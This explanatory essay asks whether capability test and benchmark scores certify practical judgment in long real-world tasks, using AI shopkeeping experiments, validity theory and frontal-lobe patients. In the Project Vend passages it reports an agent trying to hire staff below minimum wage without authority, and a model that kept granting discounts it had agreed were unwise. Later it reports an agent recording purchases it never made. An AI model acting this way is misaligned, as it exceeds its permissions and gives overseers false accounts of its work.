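# Whether capability test scores certify practical judgment in extended real-world tasks

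## What test scores, practical judgment and certification mean

A capability test is a standardised set of tasks with fixed scoring, used to measure what a person or an AI system can do. Examples include school examinations, intelligence tests and the benchmarks on which AI companies report their results. Employers use the scores to decide whom to hire, clinicians rely partly on them to judge a patient's independence, and companies use them to decide whether to deploy AI systems. Unlike the test, the work that follows often runs for weeks, and nobody lays out its problems in advance. Psychologists have long asked how far a score on a short, well-defined test justifies trust in performance on such work, and AI developers now face the same question about their systems.

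A test item might be to calculate how much a shop gains if it buys a six-pack of a soft drink for $15 and sells it to a customer who offers $100. The answer is $85, and responses can be scored instantly against a marking key.

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products and to keep its balance above zero. It could search the web, keep notes, message customers, change prices and pay Andon Labs staff by the hour to restock the fridge. It had to decide for itself what to sell, at what price and for how long. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the model replied that it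 would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions.

The subtraction is unlikely to have been the obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that the same model scored 84.8% on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. (That score overstates what the model could do in the shop, because it came from the equivalent of 256 attempts per question, with a scoring model to pick among them, a method that the released version did not offer.) But nobody in the shop told the model that the offer called for a calculation.

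The largest difference between a test and a real-world task is that in a test, someone else has already found the problem. *Scientific Intelligence*, an article on problem-solving among scientists, describes academic problems as well defined, formulated by other people and supplied with all the necessary information. It describes practical problems as tending to be poorly defined, with missing facts and several workable solutions. *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving* similarly distinguishes closed problems, whose wording specifies what a solution must satisfy, from open problems, whose wording does not.

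A test question also signals what is relevant, since the numbers it gives are usually the ones that matter. The model running the shop received the Irn-Bru offer while it was also handling requests for Dutch chocolate milk and tungsten cubes. A shopkeeper has to balance competing goals, since a discount pleases the customer but reduces the margin. Feedback comes late, and some decisions can't be reversed. The store's steepest loss came from a large purchase of metal cubes that the model then offered below cost, and the money was gone by the time the loss appeared in the accounts. An exam ends when time runs out, while a shopkeeper has to notice when to stop. The model kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer mentioned it.

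Work of this kind is an extended task, with many dependent steps, an order and priorities set by the worker, and feedback that comes late. Extended tasks differ from tests by degree, and psychologists have built laboratory tasks that restore some of what ordinary tests leave out. In *No sex difference in an everyday multitasking paradigm*, for example, participants prepare a meeting room in a simulated office while they deal with interruptions and remember instructions for later.

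### Practical judgment

Practical judgment means making good decisions when goals compete and information is incomplete. These decisions are about what to pursue, when to stop, when to ask and which rule applies. The definition covers only decisions that an observer could check. For example, anyone with the shop's messages and accounts can see whether the shopkeeper took the $100, without a theory of its internal workings.

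Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) gives examples of the other parts of the definition from a later phase of the shop, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the shopkeeping agent and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to sign. They had failed to see which rule applied until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent began negotiating to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. This was below California's minimum wage, and the agent had no authority to hire anyone, so it should have asked first.

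The contrast between practical judgment and tested ability goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. In Book VI, chapter 8, he remarks that young people become geometers and mathematicians, yet nobody expects a young person to have practical wisdom. He explains that young people can grasp the abstractions of mathematics, but practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particulars, which comes from experience and so takes time. In chapter 7, he gives the example of someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light. That person will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome.

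In Book VI of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle observes that mathematical and practical judgment fail differently. Pleasure and pain corrupt judgments about what to do, but not the judgment that a triangle's angles equal two right angles (chapter 5). A person can also reach the right end by bad reasoning, so good deliberation must be right in its end, manner and timing (chapter 9). Scoring practical judgment by results can therefore mislead, because a shopkeeper, for example, can make money by luck.

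Aristotle was repeating a common opinion about the young, and he offered no measurements. Practical wisdom in his sense is also a virtue, tied to knowing what is good for human beings, so it requires more than practical judgment does. His explanation does not apply straightforwardly to a language model, which has had no youth and was trained on an enormous record of other people's experience with particular cases. It is an open question whether reading about such cases counts as experience of them.

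Clinicians who work with older people have tried to test practical judgment directly. *Practical judgment in aging* (Sergeyev, Heller-Wight and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the ability to evaluate information, anticipate consequences and respond adaptively, drawing on executive functions, social and emotional skills and prior experience. The researchers used the Test of Practical Judgment, in which an examiner reads out 15 everyday scenarios about safety, medicine, money and social life. The person says what they would do, and a rater scores each answer from 0 to 3. Because the answers are open-ended, the test is closer to real life than a multiple-choice test. But hearing a scenario read aloud still alerts the person that something needs deciding, so the researchers also asked someone in at least weekly contact with each participant to rate the participant's judgment in daily life.

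### Terms for people and for machines

Executive functions are the abilities that direct behaviour towards goals, such as planning, inhibition and flexible switching. A standard measure is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out a sorting rule from the examiner's feedback and adjust when the rule changes without warning. Premnath, Nester and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental validity of the Test of Practical Judgment*, treat judgment as one aspect of executive functioning and note that clinicians often use tests like the card sort as proxies for judgment. In their study of 97 older adults, adding one form of the Test of Practical Judgment to these proxies raised the explained share of variation in diagnosis by about three percentage points, a barely statistically significant gain. Because the study measured diagnosis rather than everyday behaviour, it leaves open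 how well either kind of test reflects what people do at home.

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems that do not depend on learned knowledge. Psychologists usually measure it with puzzles such as matrices, which are grids of figures with one piece missing. Some definitions of intelligence cover much more than these puzzles test. *Problem-Solving and Intelligence* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann, 2020) quotes the German psychologist Wilhelm Stern, who in 1914 called intelligence "a general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life". The psychologist Robert Sternberg and his colleagues later argued for a separate practical intelligence, based on know-how that nobody explicitly teaches. According to *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence*, their measures of it correlated with one another but not so much with conventional tests of fluid intelligence,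 though this evidence comes from the same school that proposed the distinction.

A benchmark is a capability test for AI systems, usually with automatic scoring. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, reports on a review of more than four hundred benchmarks, which found that about half of the papers behind them did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure. Benchmarks may lack what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures, or ecological validity, the degree to which its results correspond to behaviour in everyday settings.

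An agent is an AI system that acts through tools over many steps towards a goal. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest form as a program that runs a language model in a loop, with the model calling a tool at each turn based on its objective and what has happened so far. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, stores the notes and handles retries. The same model can do much better in a better harness, so a score measures the model and harness together.

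An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A one-hour horizon at 50% means that the system finishes about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person an hour, not that it can work unsupervised for an hour. Researchers have measured roughly exponential growth in time horizons, though Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, caution that it remains contested whether the measure carries over to messier work.

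Chen and colleagues also distinguish three things that people call "long". The length of a task is the number of successive decisions it takes, whoever does it. Context length is the amount of text that a model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is whether the whole system keeps information from one step or session to the next. A model with a long context may retain nothing between sessions, and a harness that keeps good summaries can help a model with a short context complete a long task. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the breakdowns in their simulated vending business and the moment when the model's context filled up, so a larger context may not help an agent that loses track of its task.

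Finally, propensity is what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do. An employee asked the model running the office shop why it gave staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff. The model agreed that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could state the argument against the discounts. A test of business arithmetic would not have detected its tendency to grant them anyway, which Anthropic speculated came from training the model to be a helpful assistant and leaving it too willing to grant requests.

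### Rank, predict, certify

Good test scores can be used to support at least three claims. The first is that the scores rank candidates by how well they did on the test. The second is that the scores predict outcomes on average, so people or systems with higher scores tend to do better at the real work. The third and strongest is that a score certifies a candidate, meaning that it is sufficient reason to trust this particular person or system with this particular task.

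Ranking is the least demanding use of a test score. Bean and colleagues mention puzzle games on LinkedIn that tell players they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". The games may rank players accurately by finishing time, but that ranking doesn't show how smart the players are.

A test used for prediction has a criterion, the real-world outcome it is meant to predict, and a validity coefficient, the correlation r between scores and the criterion in a given population. If r is 0.5, the score accounts for a quarter of the variance in the criterion (r² = 0.25). The spread of outcomes around a linear prediction is still √(1 − r²), or about 87%, of the original spread, so the typical error in predicting one person's outcome is only about 13% smaller than if everyone were predicted to get the average. An employer filling five hundred posts can benefit greatly from such a test, but the score is a much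 weaker guide to how any one applicant will do.

The simulation by Backlund and Petersson shows the gap in a single set of results. Each AI model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day, and played five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, with an average final worth of $2,218, against $907 for the next model, o3-mini, and $844 for the one human who tried. As a forecast, the average says that Sonnet was the best bet. But its worst run ended at $476, below where it started, and in at least one run it sold nothing at all. An owner with one machine gets one run. (The human's steadier-looking record is no certificate either, since it rests on a single attempt.)

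Certification is therefore a claim about a named system, a named task and an agreed rate of failure. It does not require certainty. A failure rate that is acceptable when selling soft drinks from a fridge would be unacceptable in a hospital pharmacy. Safeguards also change what needs certifying. In the second phase of the office shop, the agent had no access to a payment interface, so it had to go through a human before each purchase. The business did much better in that phase, and weeks at a loss largely disappeared, but Anthropic still judged the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" to be wide.

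Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, thought humans could hardly do much better at the office vending business. Petersson was judging his own firm's operation, and the job is narrow. When *Fortune* journalists tried out another of the firm's agents with dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event. In *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents manage a network of vending machines and pay for every restocking visit, four of five agents did worse than a simple rule-based method of stock control. An agent that has proved reliable with one machine cannot automatically be trusted with a network of them.

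Different kinds of study support different claims, so it makes sense to group the evidence by study design. Correlations in large human samples show how well tests rank people and predict performance on average, but provide almost no evidence about any one person. A single brain-injured patient who passes the tests but cannot manage an ordinary day is enough to show that passing does not certify practical judgment, though one case cannot establish how common the pattern is. When researchers give language models many tests, they learn whether the tests rank the models in the same order. Repeated runs of a simulated long task show the spread of a system's results and its worst case, which certification needs, but only in a simplified world. Expert reviewers can judge whether a finished piece of work is good enough to use, but they may see little of the decisions that produced it. Field use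 provides the evidence closest to the claim that matters to an owner or employer, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Between the two phases of the office shop, Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools, so the shop's better financial results cannot show how much a more capable model contributed.

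## What must hold before a score can stand for judgment

A test score summarises answers that a candidate has already given, so using it to decide whether to trust the candidate with future work requires several inferences. Each rests on assumptions that the score cannot confirm. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed that test users state these inferences as an explicit argument from the score to the decision, then gather evidence on the most doubtful steps. In this account, the validity of a test result is the strength of that argument.

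Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place new students. Those who reach the pass mark take calculus, and the rest take a remedial algebra course. This policy makes sense only if calculus requires some algebra, the test measures that algebra reliably, and students who reach the pass mark know enough of it to succeed. It also depends on assumptions that are easier to miss, such as that the remedial course works. If it doesn't, there is no point in sending anyone there, however accurate the test is.

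### The four links from score to trust

In its usual form, the argument is a chain with four links: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

Scoring fails when the score depends on something other than how good the answers are, as when a program that accepts only "85" rejects "eighty-five dollars". Practical judgment is harder to score than arithmetic because a shopkeeper's problem can have several good solutions, and nobody can list them all in advance. The Test of Practical Judgment uses a human rater to deal with this, but then the score also depends on who does the rating.

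Generalisation extends a score from the questions on the test to other questions of the same kind, and from one sitting to another. Kane points out that people say "John got a 60 on the placement test" without adding the date, the room or the name of the marker, and so assume that these details made no difference. For a language model, the missing details include the exact wording of the prompt and chance variation in a single run. The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its numbers are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

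Extrapolation is the step from answers on test questions to behaviour outside the test. The office shop's Irn-Bru offer is a problem of extrapolation, and a test with more subtraction questions would not have predicted how the model handled it. Evidence for this step has to come from watching candidates do the work, or at least from good reasons to think that the work and the test draw on the same processes. There are good reasons in the algebra case, since students use algebra to solve calculus problems. A science quiz is much further removed from a month of running a shop.

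*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI models ranked on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests). Two benchmarks were more likely to rank the models alike if they shared an answer format, such as multiple choice, and this mattered more than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. Going from answering questions to running a business is a larger change than switching answer formats, so it could well reorder the models too.

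The decision link goes from expected performance to an action. It requires that the pass mark be set correctly and that the alternatives be worse. In the *AutoVend* benchmark, most agents did worse than a simple rule for restocking. An owner who used the ranking to choose the best agent could therefore still have made a bad decision.

A strong link does not make up for a weak one. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four links, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 66% sure of the whole chain (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Researchers have also tended to study the easier links. Extrapolation is harder to study because it requires data from outside the test. Kane cites the psychometricians Leonard Feldt and Robert Brennan, who explained that their field gave far more attention to the consistency of scores than to validity because consistency has a rigorous mathematical theory and researchers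 can calculate it from the test data alone.

### Validity belongs to a use of a score

An argument for a score's validity supports a particular conclusion, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, extended the idea from conclusions to actions. He warned that showing that a test measures some characteristic well does not settle whether anyone should use it for a given purpose, which also depends on the consequences. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) explains that the American professional standards for testing likewise define validity in relation to proposed uses.

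In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects to using the word "validity" for two incompatible concerns. He would keep the evidence for what a score means separate from the defence of using it. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent has to address both, whichever terms they use. For example, even a perfect measure of bookkeeping skill would be a poor reason to give an agent the company's bank card with no spending limit.

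Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, turned these ideas into a procedure for AI. It begins with the claim that someone wants to make and asks whether the claim is about a criterion, which people can observe directly, or about a construct such as reasoning, which they cannot. It then asks for up to five kinds of evidence:

- content validity: the test covers the relevant material
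- criterion validity: scores predict an outcome or agree with an established standard
- construct validity: the test measures the intended ability and not some other one
- external validity: the result holds in other settings
- consequential validity: using the score has acceptable effects

Salaudeen and colleagues use the science benchmark GPQA as their main example. The narrowest claim, that a system can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, mainly requires evidence that the questions cover those fields and that the result would hold for similar questions. A claim about answering scientific questions in general also requires evidence that GPQA scores predict results elsewhere, for instance in graduate exams, and Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced the benchmark. A claim about general reasoning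 would also require evidence that the score doesn't simply reflect specialist knowledge or memory. Practical judgment in a shop is at least as far from what GPQA tests as any of these abilities.

The procedure keeps the narrow claims, which a blanket rejection of benchmarks would also reject. It does not settle how much evidence is enough, and the paper acknowledges that the ratings in its GPQA example are subjective. The paper recommends setting the acceptable risk in advance and requiring stronger evidence where mistakes do more harm.

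### What benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers provide this kind of evidence. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models left 2,189 papers. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors claimed.

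Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 22% did not define what they were measuring, and 47.8% of the definitions in the other papers were contested. Roughly one in eight benchmarks took all its questions from data that was easy to get. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others could not easily tell a real lead from noise. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

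The evidence was weakest on extrapolation. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Even the complete tasks could be short. One of the reviewers' examples is writing a correct database query from a plain-language description, which requires no decisions about priorities or when to stop.

These figures describe what authors reported, and a benchmark may predict real work well even if nobody has checked. Two reviewers read only 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and everything published after 2024, so it misses many of the newer tests of agents on long tasks.

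### What a correlation is worth for one candidate

Suppose someone has done the missing work and found a correlation of r between scores and real-world outcomes. We can then calculate how much a score helps in judging one candidate.

Let X be the test score and Y the outcome, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve (a joint normal distribution). Then Y = rX + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z stands for everything that affects the outcome but is unrelated to the score. On a graph with X and Z as axes, the candidates form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction. Above-average scorers occupy the half of the graph where X is positive. Candidates with above-average outcomes occupy another half, rotated from it by an angle of arccos(r). The two halves overlap in a wedge with an angle of π − arccos(r). Dividing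 this by π, the angle of a half, gives the share of above-average scorers who also have above-average outcomes:

1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation r | Above-average scorers with above-average outcomes | Wrong passes per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 14 |
| 0.988 | 95% | 5 |

Psychologists have measured correlations between tests and job performance that are well below 0.9. At r = 0.5, a test would still be useful to an employer with 1,000 applicants for 500 posts. Hiring the top half by score would bring in about 333 people who turn out above average, compared with 250 if the employer chose at random. But the other 167 hires would be below average, and the employer could not identify them from their scores.

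A higher pass mark helps up to a point. If the employer hires only the top tenth of scorers, about 84% of them will be above average at the job. But a job that requires high scores often requires high performance too. If the job requires someone in the top tenth for actual performance, only about 32% of the top tenth of scorers will qualify.

How many wrong passes are tolerable depends on how the loss from a wrong pass compares with the gain from a right one. Let G be the gain from trusting a candidate who is good enough, L the loss from trusting one who is not, and p the probability that a passing candidate is good enough. Trusting a passing candidate is worthwhile on average only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that p must exceed L/(G + L). With average performance as the standard, a test with r = 0.5 gives p = 67%, so relying on it is worthwhile only if the loss is less than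 twice the gain. If the loss is 19 times the gain, p must exceed 95%, which requires a correlation above 0.988.

When an agent is supervised, passing even a modest test may justify a trial, because an owner who can dismiss the agent after one bad week loses little if the test wrongly passed it.

### The best case for scores, and whether it carries over to AI

People who do well on one demanding test tend to do well on others, even ones that look very different. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) describes the leading theory of this pattern, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of cognitive abilities. It has three layers, with narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom and broad capabilities such as reasoning above them. A general factor, *g*, is at the top and accounts for the correlations among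 the capabilities. Psychologists still dispute what *g* is, but most accept that it fits the data.

The best argument for relying on scores is that practical judgment may also draw on the general factor. If it does, almost any demanding test carries some information about judgment, including tests that look nothing like the job. An ordinary test, though imperfect, will then improve an employer's odds of hiring someone with good judgment.

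The argument depends on a correlation among people, and a correlation describes a population. For example, drivers who can read the bottom line of an eye chart can usually read road signs, because both depend on eyesight. A driver who has memorised the chart gets the same score, but that score is no evidence that the driver can read road signs.

Language models may have memorised much of a test, because their training data can include its questions. Bean and colleagues note that this inclusion is likely even when developers act in good faith. When other researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models scored significantly lower on them, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data. Developers also keep the techniques that raise scores on popular benchmarks, which gradually fits their methods to those benchmarks.

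The effect of test preparation on prediction depends on how evenly developers prepare their models. Suppose that preparation does nothing for real work, varies from model to model independently of ability, and doubles the variance of the scores. A correlation of 0.5 between scores and real work then falls to 0.35, and the share of above-average scorers who are also above average at the work falls from 67% to about 62%. If preparation instead raises every model's score by the same amount, the ranking and the correlation don't change, but a pass mark set before the preparation now lets weaker models through, so the test certifies models less reliably.

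The best case for relying on test scores still has some force for AI, since models that rank high on one capability benchmark tend to rank high on others. But correlations between tests don't guarantee a correlation with success on real tasks. If one benchmark correlates at 0.6 with another, and the other correlates at 0.6 with success on real tasks, the correlation between the first benchmark and real tasks could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, so evaluators need to measure it directly.

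Freiesleben argues that researchers should find out how abilities relate to one another in language models before they say what a benchmark measures. The idea comes from Cronbach and Meehl, who held that a construct such as reasoning gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of relations to other abilities and to observable things. A researcher would first propose such a network, for example by stating that reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The researcher would then build benchmarks for narrow tasks, combine them into scores for broader capabilities, and check whether the scores of many models show the predicted pattern. If they don't, either the benchmarks or the network must change.

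Freiesleben prefers this network account of validity to two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom requires that an ability exist and cause the scores, which is hard to show for reasoning in a language model. Messick and Kane's approach avoids that problem, but Freiesleben thinks it does little to clarify what an ability such as reasoning is. Borsboom criticizes the network account, arguing that correlations alone can never establish what a test measures. Freiesleben agrees that correlations don't prove a cause, but replies that if there is a cause, it should produce the expected correlations, so their absence would count against the theory. Networks are also easier to study in models than in people, because a researcher can give the same model hundreds of tests.

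A more serious difficulty is where the network should come from. Freiesleben suggests starting with the theory of human abilities, partly because people who hear that a model can "reason" will assume it has the abilities that go with reasoning in people. He accepts that abilities may be structured differently in language models, and cites studies suggesting very high reasoning scores alongside very low working memory. When theory and data conflict, he would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. That is reasonable for a badly made benchmark, but it could also lead researchers to explain away results that show how models differ from people.

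Salaudeen and colleagues allow a more direct route, in which a benchmark that reliably predicts a particular outcome is valid for that use even if nobody knows what ability it measures. This is enough while new models resemble those in the study. If training methods change, the correlation alone can't show whether the prediction still holds, but a well-tested network could at least show that the usual pattern of abilities had changed.

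### Why failing can count for more than passing

In the bell-curve model above, high and low scores are equally informative. At r = 0.5, a third of above-average scorers turn out below average at the work, and the same share of below-average scorers turn out above average. In practice a low score can be much more decisive than a high one, because people often know that the job is impossible without a certain ability, and the correlation does not capture that knowledge.

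Suppose that a job requires two unrelated abilities, that half of all candidates have each one, and that a test detects one of them perfectly. Everyone who fails the test will also fail at the job, but so will half of those who pass. The correlation between passing and succeeding is about 0.58. If the job requires five such abilities, everyone who fails the test will still fail at the job, but only one in sixteen of those who pass will succeed. Extended tasks resemble the case with five abilities. An agent running a shop, for example, needs arithmetic, but it also needs to notice offers, remember orders and know when to ask.

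Kane's algebra test has the same asymmetry. The college can conclude that a student with a low score will struggle in calculus by assuming only that calculus requires algebra and that the test measures algebra. To conclude that a student who passes is ready for calculus, it must also assume that the pass mark is high enough.

A low score can also be misleading, because the candidate may not have shown everything it can do. Messick discussed a spelling test in which a teacher reads the words aloud. A child who does badly may be unable to spell, or may be deaf, distracted or uninterested. The teacher can correctly report that the child failed, but would need to rule out the other explanations before concluding that the child can't spell.

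With AI systems, the setup of the test can have a similar effect. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier benchmark study that had given models worked examples before the questions. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25 on four benchmarks with open answers and exact-match scoring, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. The researchers think the likely cause was answer format, which the examples had helped models get right. The figures are rough because only three models appeared in both studies, but they suggest that some low scores had little to do with what the benchmarks were supposed to measure.

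The tested ability must also be necessary under the conditions of the job. A model that is poor at mental arithmetic can still run a shop if it has a calculator.

A low score is most decisive when the test conditions match those of the job. If a shop owner tests an agent with the instructions and tools it will have in the shop, and it repeatedly fails at something the shop requires, the owner can reject it without asking whether it might do better with a different prompt. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder for a developer, because a later user may find a prompt or tool that the testers missed.

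## Brain-injured patients who pass the tests and fail in daily life

Tested ability and practical judgment usually go together in people, which is the best argument for relying on test scores, but brain damage can separate them. A patient known as EVR was an accountant who had been prudent and responsible at work and at home until he was 35, when surgeons removed a tumour from his brain. The surgery damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017).

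Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported in 1985 that EVR's behaviour changed profoundly after the operation and stayed that way for eight years. He lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a business venture and divorced twice. Even relatively simple tasks took him hours, according to *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). Yet his IQ was over 130, higher than that of about 98% of people, and he scored highly on tests of executive function such as verbal fluency, in which a person lists as many words as possible that begin with a given letter.

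People had evidence of EVR's failures in daily life, but because his measured intelligence was superior, they took him for a malingerer, someone who fakes an illness.

*A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* describes one controversial explanation for normal IQs after frontal damage, which is that older intelligence tests did not measure fluid intelligence well enough. If so, a better test might have detected what patients like EVR had lost. But when Tranel and colleagues gave patients a matrix test, they found no link between frontal damage and lower scores.

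### Simple tasks with nobody in charge

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, tried to reproduce this kind of failure in a measurable form. They studied three patients with traumatic injuries to the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a variety of frontal-lobe tests. They then gave the patients two new tests, made up of fairly simple tasks, that took 15 to 30 minutes.

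In the Six Elements test, a person has 15 minutes to divide between six tasks. They can switch whenever they like, within some rules about the order of the tasks and the time for each. The difficulty is in switching tasks without being prompted.

The original Multiple Errands test took place in a shopping street near a London hospital. Participants had to buy things such as a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, and find the information they needed to send a postcard. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little money as possible.

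Antoniak, Clores and colleagues (2019), in *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, adapted the errands for large department stores. The participant carries a clipboard with a list of tasks and nine rules, and has $10 to spend. The tasks include buying a toothbrush, writing down a headline from a particular magazine, returning something to customer service and meeting the examiner at a set place ten minutes after the start. The examiner answers questions before the test, but once it begins may reply only "I'll leave that up to you" or "Do your best".

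Two raters follow the participant around the store and write down what happens. Each omitted or partly completed task adds one point to the score, as does each broken rule, so a higher score is worse. Taking too long to choose an item counts as a partial failure. Afterwards, the examiner asks the participant about any errors.

Raters who count errors don't have to list every good solution in advance. When two trained raters followed 14 healthy adults, they agreed closely on most of the counts (0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on how often people used strategies, although strategy use may reveal more about judgment than the number of errors does.

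All three of Shallice and Burgess's patients had severe difficulty with both of the original tests and typically spent too long on individual tasks. On the errands, they did significantly worse than nine people without brain injuries. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not reactivate it after a delay unless something in front of them signalled it.

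This would explain why a patient can pass the card-sorting test and fail Six Elements. In card sorting, the examiner's feedback on each card soon shows that the rule has changed. In Six Elements, a half-finished page prompts the patient to continue that task, and nothing on the desk reminds the patient of the other five.

Later work by Manly and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave patients the Hotel task, a more realistic version of Six Elements, and found that they did better with an occasional sound to draw their attention back to the overall goal. If a sound was enough to help, the patients must still have known what they were supposed to do.

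### When the examiner supplies the structure

Clinicians call this combination of good test results and poor everyday functioning the frontal lobe paradox. In The Conversation's *Frontal lobe paradox*, Melanie George and Sam Gilbert explain that the structure and routine of a rehabilitation ward can in effect substitute for a patient's frontal lobes. An examiner does much the same during a test by choosing the task, stating the rules and saying when to start and stop, so the patient only has to respond.

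Interviews have the same problem, and they also rely on patients' beliefs about themselves. Frontal damage can impair self-monitoring, so some patients sincerely deny that they need help. Such a patient may give an interviewer a sensible account of how to make dinner but be unable to make it.

This matters when an interview decides who gets care. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, social workers and care managers in England and Wales usually judge whether a person has the mental capacity to decline support. George and Gilbert write that these professionals tend to rely on a short face-to-face interview and that many have little or no specialist training in brain injury. They describe a woman with a serious brain injury who convinced one professional after another that she was safe living alone. But she could not prepare her own meals and forgot the medication that kept her alive, and she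 died at home soon afterwards.

Several people had assessed this woman and reached the same conclusion. If every interview supplies the structure that a patient lacks at home, their agreement offers little reassurance, because further assessors will make the same mistake.

Community Care's *When mental capacity assessments must delve beneath what people say* quotes a 2011 paper from Britain's Social Care Institute for Excellence, which argues that capacity includes the ability to carry out a decision as well as to understand its consequences. The paper suggests that professionals may be justified in stepping in to protect someone who can understand a decision but not carry it out. However, a mistaken finding of incapacity takes away a capable person's right to decide.

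Elkana (2024), in *Navigating the "frontal lobe paradox"*, proposes that clinicians watch patients do real tasks. For example, a clinician might ask a patient to make a cup of coffee, then observe whether the patient asks where the kitchen is and starts each step unprompted. The clinician would report how many tasks the patient failed and the kinds of errors made, without comparing the patient to other people. This is closer to certification than an IQ score is, because it assesses whether this person can do this task.

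Some of Elkana's other tasks are less convincing. In one, the patient describes how they would cope with sudden changes while working in a busy restaurant kitchen or shop. The task is meant to assess insight, but patients with the frontal lobe paradox can often describe a sensible course of action and then fail to follow it. Elkana presents the whole approach as an opinion and calls for studies to validate it.

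There is also less evidence for the paradox than its reputation suggests. Neuropsychologists at the British Psychological Society say it is well known in their profession that an office assessment may give an inaccurate picture of everyday abilities. But when Newstead and colleagues screened 20,537 search results, they found only 28 relevant documents. Seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000. Position articles often cited earlier position articles, and much of the material for the public relied on one 2018 article by George and Gilbert.

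Newstead and colleagues accept that traditional tests miss some effects of frontal damage. They searched for the names of the paradox and related syndromes, so they could easily have missed studies of the same problem under other names. Some of those studies compare groups of patients with healthy people.

### How much fluid intelligence explains

Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, tested 44 patients with frontal damage and 33 healthy people. The groups were similar in age and in estimated IQ before the injuries. But on a test of fluid intelligence after the injuries, the patients averaged an IQ of 91, compared with 104 for the healthy group. So the typical patient in this study, unlike EVR, did not have outstanding scores.

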